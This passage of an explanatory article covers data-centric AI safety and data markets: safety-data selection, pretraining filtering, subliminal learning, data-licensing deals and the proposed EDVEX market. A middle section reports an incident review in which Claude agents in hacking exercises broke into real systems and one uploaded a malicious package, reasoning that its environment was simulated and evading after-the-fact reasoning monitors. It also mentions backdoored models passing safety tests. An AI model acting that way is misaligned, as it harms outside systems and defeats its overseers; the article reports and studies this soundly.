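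They also found that adding safety examples at random gave erratic results and sometimes made things worse. DataRx instead selects examples that teach the model something it does not yet do. It records the model's internal activity for a set of refusals and a set of harmful answers. For each candidate example, it measures how much closer the recommended answer is to a refusal than the model's own answer is, and picks the examples with the widest gap. When the team added 1% of safety examples to the training data of Llama3-8B-Instruct, harmful requests succeeded 59.23% of the time with random examples and 13.70% with the chosen ones.

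That result is good evidence for Jia's view that it is useful to know what each piece of data contributes. The method also combines data-centric and model-side work, since the software has to use information from inside the model to choose the data.

A second remedy had a smaller effect. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) selects the safety data that a developer uses before release, so that the safety training better survives later fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples. It simulates a step of harmful training and favours the safety examples that leave the model performing well afterwards. Training on the selection was 2.46 times faster than training on the full safety dataset. With 5,000 examples, however, the harmfulness score was 61%, compared with 65% for a random selection. T-Vaccine, a model-side method that disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training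 to make it more robust, reached 51.3% with the same number of examples. Changing the training method therefore helped more than changing the data, but neither came close to solving the problem. Using the selection with T-Vaccine and a similar method improved the scores by about three points and cut training time by more than half.

Since the data looks harmless, a developer also has to test the model again after fine-tuning. Even this test can fail against an attacker. Qi and colleagues showed that a model with a backdoor can look almost as safe as the original in such a test.

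### What a content filter can remove

The best result for the data side comes from outside Jia's group. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are generally enough to undo the safeguards developers add after the main training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, focusing on areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

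Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. A small text classifier could then check the rest, and the two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training set. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered text. These models had little knowledge of the filtered topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about those topics, more than ten times as many as models with the best model-side safeguards in the comparison.

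The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a model-side method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped against this. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information, and they recommend using several layers of defence.

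*Deep Ignorance* supports data-centric safety in general more than it supports data valuation. The team filtered documents by topic, using a word list and a classifier, without having to estimate what any one document contributed. This approach suits knowledge, which is found in identifiable documents, but a model's habits and preferences may not be traceable to particular documents in the same way.

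In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

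A person or program that reads such data for its content will find only numbers. A provenance record could show which model wrote them and under what instructions, which is a good argument for keeping such records. But the record helps only if someone already knows or suspects that the teacher has an unwanted trait. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, fine-tuning differently might be a model-side remedy. The paper concentrates on open-weight models, however, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

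### Agents that pursue a task recklessly

In the paper on risk management, Qi and colleagues distinguish security, which protects a system from malicious people, from safety, which protects the outside world from the system. They class data poisoning as a security problem and argue that security is often a precondition for safety. Jia's remark that a learning system has no wall against outside data is also about security, and it applies less clearly to failures that no attacker caused.

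Anthropic described four such failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. The tasks were hacking exercises, and the prompts said there was no internet access. A configuration error had given the models access anyway, and they broke into real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

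Anthropic's investigators found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, which tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and were willing to keep working at the task even when it could cause harm. When the investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and added stronger hints that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

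Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no definitive cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, did contain biased reasoning. But it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. The cause may still lie in the data, spread thinly over many examples. That would be hard to trace with data attribution, which works best when a few examples matter much more than the rest. The in-run method that Jia co-developed has also been shown on GPT-2, a far smaller model than these agents.

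Changing the training helped. When Anthropic added practice tasks meant to teach better conduct, biased reasoning became less frequent on a separate test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Such practice tasks fall between data-centric and model-side work. They are training data in a broad sense, but the model generates its own attempts at them, and the reward determines what it learns.

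On the model side, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught them. Monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had written so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. The simplest safeguard, which involved neither the data nor the model, was to cut the test environments off from the internet as intended. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all four incidents.

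## What public data deals show about payment and provenance

The experiments on poisoning and fine-tuning start with a dataset already collected. Jia's argument about payment concerns an earlier stage, when people create the data and companies buy it. She and her co-authors claim that the creators get almost nothing, and that the supply of good data will shrink as a result. They support the first claim with a list of 73 publicly known data deals in their position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

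### Who was paid

The list covers 2016 to 2025. The team compiled it from public reports and filings, and cross-checked it against other people's lists. For each deal they recorded the buyer, the seller, the type of data, the price and any revenue shared with the people who created the data. Most sellers are aggregators, such as publishers, photo libraries and online forums, which hold many people's work. News accounts for 26 deals, images for 16, academic writing for 15 and users' own posts for 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals.

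No amount is public for 57 of the 73 deals. Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with generators, and only one of these has a public figure, $2,500. Another 15 deals have public prices, totaling $677.3 million, but no revenue sharing.

That comparison is inexact. The $2,500 is the price per book in a HarperCollins deal, so the total paid to authors was presumably higher. The $677.3 million includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million agreement with OpenAI but only one year of Reddit's $60 million agreement with Google. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits. Two of the six revenue-sharing deals, those with the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata, share money with news publishers, who may or may not pass it on to their writers.

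Newspapers pay their staff reporters a salary, so those reporters have been paid for their articles even if they get no share of a data sale. Reddit's users are a clearer case of unpaid work. According to Jia and colleagues, Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

The team acknowledges that many deals are private and that its list leans towards large, English-language and American ones, so six out of 73 is not an estimate for the whole market. A small company that pays photographers for a specialised dataset, for example, would rarely make the news. The list also contains nothing about whether payment led people to supply better data, or whether models trained on better-paid data were safer, so it cannot be used to test those parts of Jia's case.

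### Three faults that feed one another

Jia and colleagues blame three faults in the market. The first is lost provenance. When someone copies a dataset, the record of its licence and of people's consent often disappears. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the licences present contained errors. The second is unequal bargaining power. Each user accepts standard terms with a click, while the platform negotiates one contract for everybody's work. The third is one-off pricing, in which the buyer pays the same sum even if the data proves unusually useful or the buyer trains more models on it.

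Poor provenance and poor payment make each other worse. A photographer who cannot show that her pictures are in a dataset has little bargaining power, so she is likely to accept a single payment or none. She then has no financial reason to correct labels or keep consent records up to date, so provenance deteriorates further.

This is a plausible mechanism, but the deals show only that the faults occur together. Some entries suggest that fixing one fault would change little. Reddit could work out whom to pay because posts carry a username, but its terms of use don't oblige it to pay anyone. News Corp was large enough to bargain and could prove that it owned its articles, yet it agreed to a fixed sum. This may have suited it, since the buyer then bears the risk that the data proves useless. Jia and colleagues accept that better records would not be enough and argue for tackling all three faults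 at once.

### One dataset's path through EDVEX

Their proposed remedy is a data market design called the Equitable Data-Value Exchange, or EDVEX. Its moral basis is "data dignity", the idea championed by Jaron Lanier and E. Glen Weyl that people deserve recognition and payment for the data they create. It also borrows from data unions, in which contributors bargain as a group. EDVEX would form a new union for each task, rather than keep a settled membership as traditional data collectives do.

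Suppose a Norwegian cycling club has 20,000 photographs of snow-covered road signs, and a car maker wants its sign classifier to work better in winter. The figures below are invented.

1. **Trial.** The club puts a sample into a protected test environment. Software trains small, cheap models with and without the sample, and extrapolates from the results to the car maker's full-size model. It estimates that the photographs would raise accuracy by 4 percentage points.
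2. **Bundling.** The software looks for other datasets that go well with the club's. A haulage firm's night-time photographs would add 3 points alone, but the two sets together would add 10, because winter drivers see many signs in the dark.
3. **Pricing.** Developers could bid for the bundle, pay in proportion to the estimated gain, or promise a share of later revenue. The car maker pays $100,000.
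4. **Division.** The Shapley value is one possible rule for dividing the proceeds. The club adds 4 points if it joins first and 7 if it joins second, an average of 5.5 out of 10, so it gets $55,000. The haulage firm gets $45,000.
5. **Logging.** A record shows which photographs the car maker kept after filtering and which models it trained on them. Any later payments depend on this record, which could also help engineers trace a poisoned photograph to its source.

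Nobody has built EDVEX, and Jia and colleagues did not run a pilot. They list many unsolved problems. The market might have to run trials for millions of datasets at an affordable cost. Sellers would have to describe their data well enough to attract a buyer without giving away what makes it valuable. The log would have to record even small contributions without becoming too large to store. Developers may also not want to reveal how they process data.

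### Whether a small trial can set a price

The price and its division both depend on the trial in step 1. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), on which Jia is a senior author, is the best available test of such trials. The researchers prepared 23 "data recipes", training datasets that differ in their sources, quality filters or removal of duplicates. They trained small language models on each recipe and ranked the recipes by the models' error on validation text. They then compared this ranking with one from larger models, with up to a billion weights, whose settings they had tuned separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

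With the usual learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, and on many individual types of text it was near zero or negative. In one comparison, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which of two datasets looked better.

A single training step shows why. If g is the gradient on the training data, g′ the gradient on the validation data and η the learning rate, the validation error changes by approximately

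−η (g′ · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term contains the same dot product that the in-run valuation method uses and measures how well the training data suits the validation data. H describes the curvature of the error as the weights change. When η is tiny, the first term determines which dataset ranks higher. The second term grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can reverse that ranking.

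The remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three small models in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues' proof that the method preserves the ranking covers only a simplified kind of network, and in their experiments they trained each model on each text only once.

These results make EDVEX more feasible by showing that a small trial can rank datasets roughly correctly. But a market needs more than a ranking. The club's $55,000 depended on the size of each gain, and the study did not test whether small trials predict that. It also compared entire training datasets, whereas the club's photographs would be a small part of one. Buyers and sellers would also have to agree on the settings in advance, because an ordinary-looking setting can reverse the result and each side could otherwise choose the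 ones that favoured it.

### Replaceable data, free services and gaming

The Shapley value lowers the pay of contributors whose data is replaceable, even before they undercut one another. If a second club offers equally good photographs of the same snowy signs, the haulage firm's share rises to $50,000 and each club gets $25,000. The car maker needs only one of the clubs, so it could also invite them to underbid each other. Critics might object that contributors of replaceable data would then keep cutting their prices until they earned almost nothing.

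Jia and colleagues reply that data that seems redundant on its own may be valuable when combined with the right other data, for example because it covers rare cases. Unions could also set minimum terms for their members. But a union can keep the price up only if most owners of similar data join, and the team concedes that it has no solution for truly interchangeable data. Much of what people post online may be interchangeable.

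Many people already receive something for their data, such as free search or a free forum. Jia and colleagues don't reject this exchange, but they want users to see what their data is worth so they can judge it. They also suggest extra payment when a company uses the data for more than the service itself. In principle, this answers the objection that users are already compensated, although the payments might disappoint them. Reddit's $60 million a year, divided equally among tens of millions of users, would come to a few dollars each at most.

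The team offers no solution to gaming, in which contributors tailor their data to the test. If the cycling club learned that the trial used photographs from Oslo, it could submit thousands of near-identical Oslo street scenes, which would score well but help little elsewhere. Keeping the test secret would make this harder, but contributors could not then check their own valuations, and EDVEX is supposed to be transparent.

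### Synthetic data and the supply of human text

If models can generate their own training text, developers may have less reason to pay people for theirs. Jia and colleagues argue that human data will still be needed to keep models accurate about the real world, especially in specialised fields and in robotics, driving and healthcare. They add that EDVEX could also pay the makers of useful synthetic data.

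Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both sides in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, another paper Jia co-wrote. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens of text. An existing model produced the synthetic data by rewriting web pages, either in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. With larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same validation error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook chapters alone was worse.

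The best mixtures therefore still consisted mostly of human text, and every rewritten page started as a page from the web. But the speed-up weakens the position of human authors, because a developer who reaches the same error with a fifth or a tenth of the training needs less of their work. The web text came from Common Crawl, a free public archive, so the team didn't need a licensing deal to get this benefit. Rewriting also makes provenance harder to establish, since an author may not recognise the new version. The study mainly measured prediction error and did not assess safety.

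Other studies suggest that good original text is still needed. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that web text rewritten as tables, tutorials or maths problems worked better than carefully filtered web text, but the choice of original text to mix in still made a substantial difference. *BeyondWeb* (2025) recommends rewriting high-quality sources and warns that there is "no silver bullet".

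None of this shows that unpaid creators are withdrawing their work. *BeyondWeb* describes a shortage of good web text, but attributes it to training budgets that have grown faster than the supply. Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals, disputes that developers have run out of material, pointing out in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that people record more of the world every year. Licensing deals show that money can open up existing archives, which fits Jia's 2023 hope that payment would release privately held data. But they can't tell us whether payment leads people to create more or better data.

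### Deals and settlements in 2025 and 2026

Large publishers still sell access on mostly secret terms. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta signed seven multi-year deals with publishers in December 2025 and has since added Condé Nast. Meta's three-year agreement with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year. An executive at People Inc., another of the publishers, called its contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", the kind of pricing that Jia and colleagues criticise. Anthropic, which had long relied on the legal doctrine of fair use, paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time in November 2026, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*.

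Revenue-sharing deals have been slow to pay out. ProRata is one of the six revenue-sharing entries on the 73-deal list, and as far as Kelly knew, it had not paid its publishers as of September 2026.

The largest change for individual creators came from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and rights holders had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments, about 70% of each award, for the week of 23 November. These payments were $2,203.56 per book, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026).

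At that rate, the first instalment for all the claimed books would total more than $960 million, well above the $677.3 million in the 73-deal list. Publishers will take part of it, since the author gets half by default for a traditionally published book. Even so, documented payments to creators no longer round to zero.

The settlement is weak support for a market like EDVEX, however, because every book earns about the same regardless of how much it contributed to the model. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had done wrong by acquiring pirated copies. By that reasoning, a developer who bought one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more. Other courts may disagree, and Reuters reported dozens of similar cases in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

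Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider the award small. A traditionally published author's half of the $3,000 is $1,500, less than the $2,500 per book in the HarperCollins deal. Payment also depends on a clear record of ownership. Claimants who disagree about how to divide the money for a book have to wait for a later round.

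Publishers are also beginning to bargain together. More than 40, including the *New York Times* and *The Economist*, have joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A licence that Yahoo took in November 2026 comes closer to EDVEX. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that publishers of any size can put their content into a shared pool run by the Internet Licensing Collective. Yahoo pays a blanket fee, tied to revenue, to use the pool in its AI search engine, and the collective divides the money according to use. Each publisher's share depends on how much of its content Yahoo uses, what for, and whether Yahoo credits the source, according to an extract that Deck (2026) posted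 under the same title.

This arrangement partly addresses all three faults, because it records use, lets small publishers bargain as a group and allows payments to grow. But the amount Yahoo pays is secret, the money goes to publishers, and the formula counts use without measuring how much the content improves a model. It also covers search answers rather than training, and the market seems to be heading the same way. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the emphasis in only 40% to 50%. Paying by use is much easier for search, because a search engine can log each page it retrieves, while a finished model contains no record of which pages shaped an answer.
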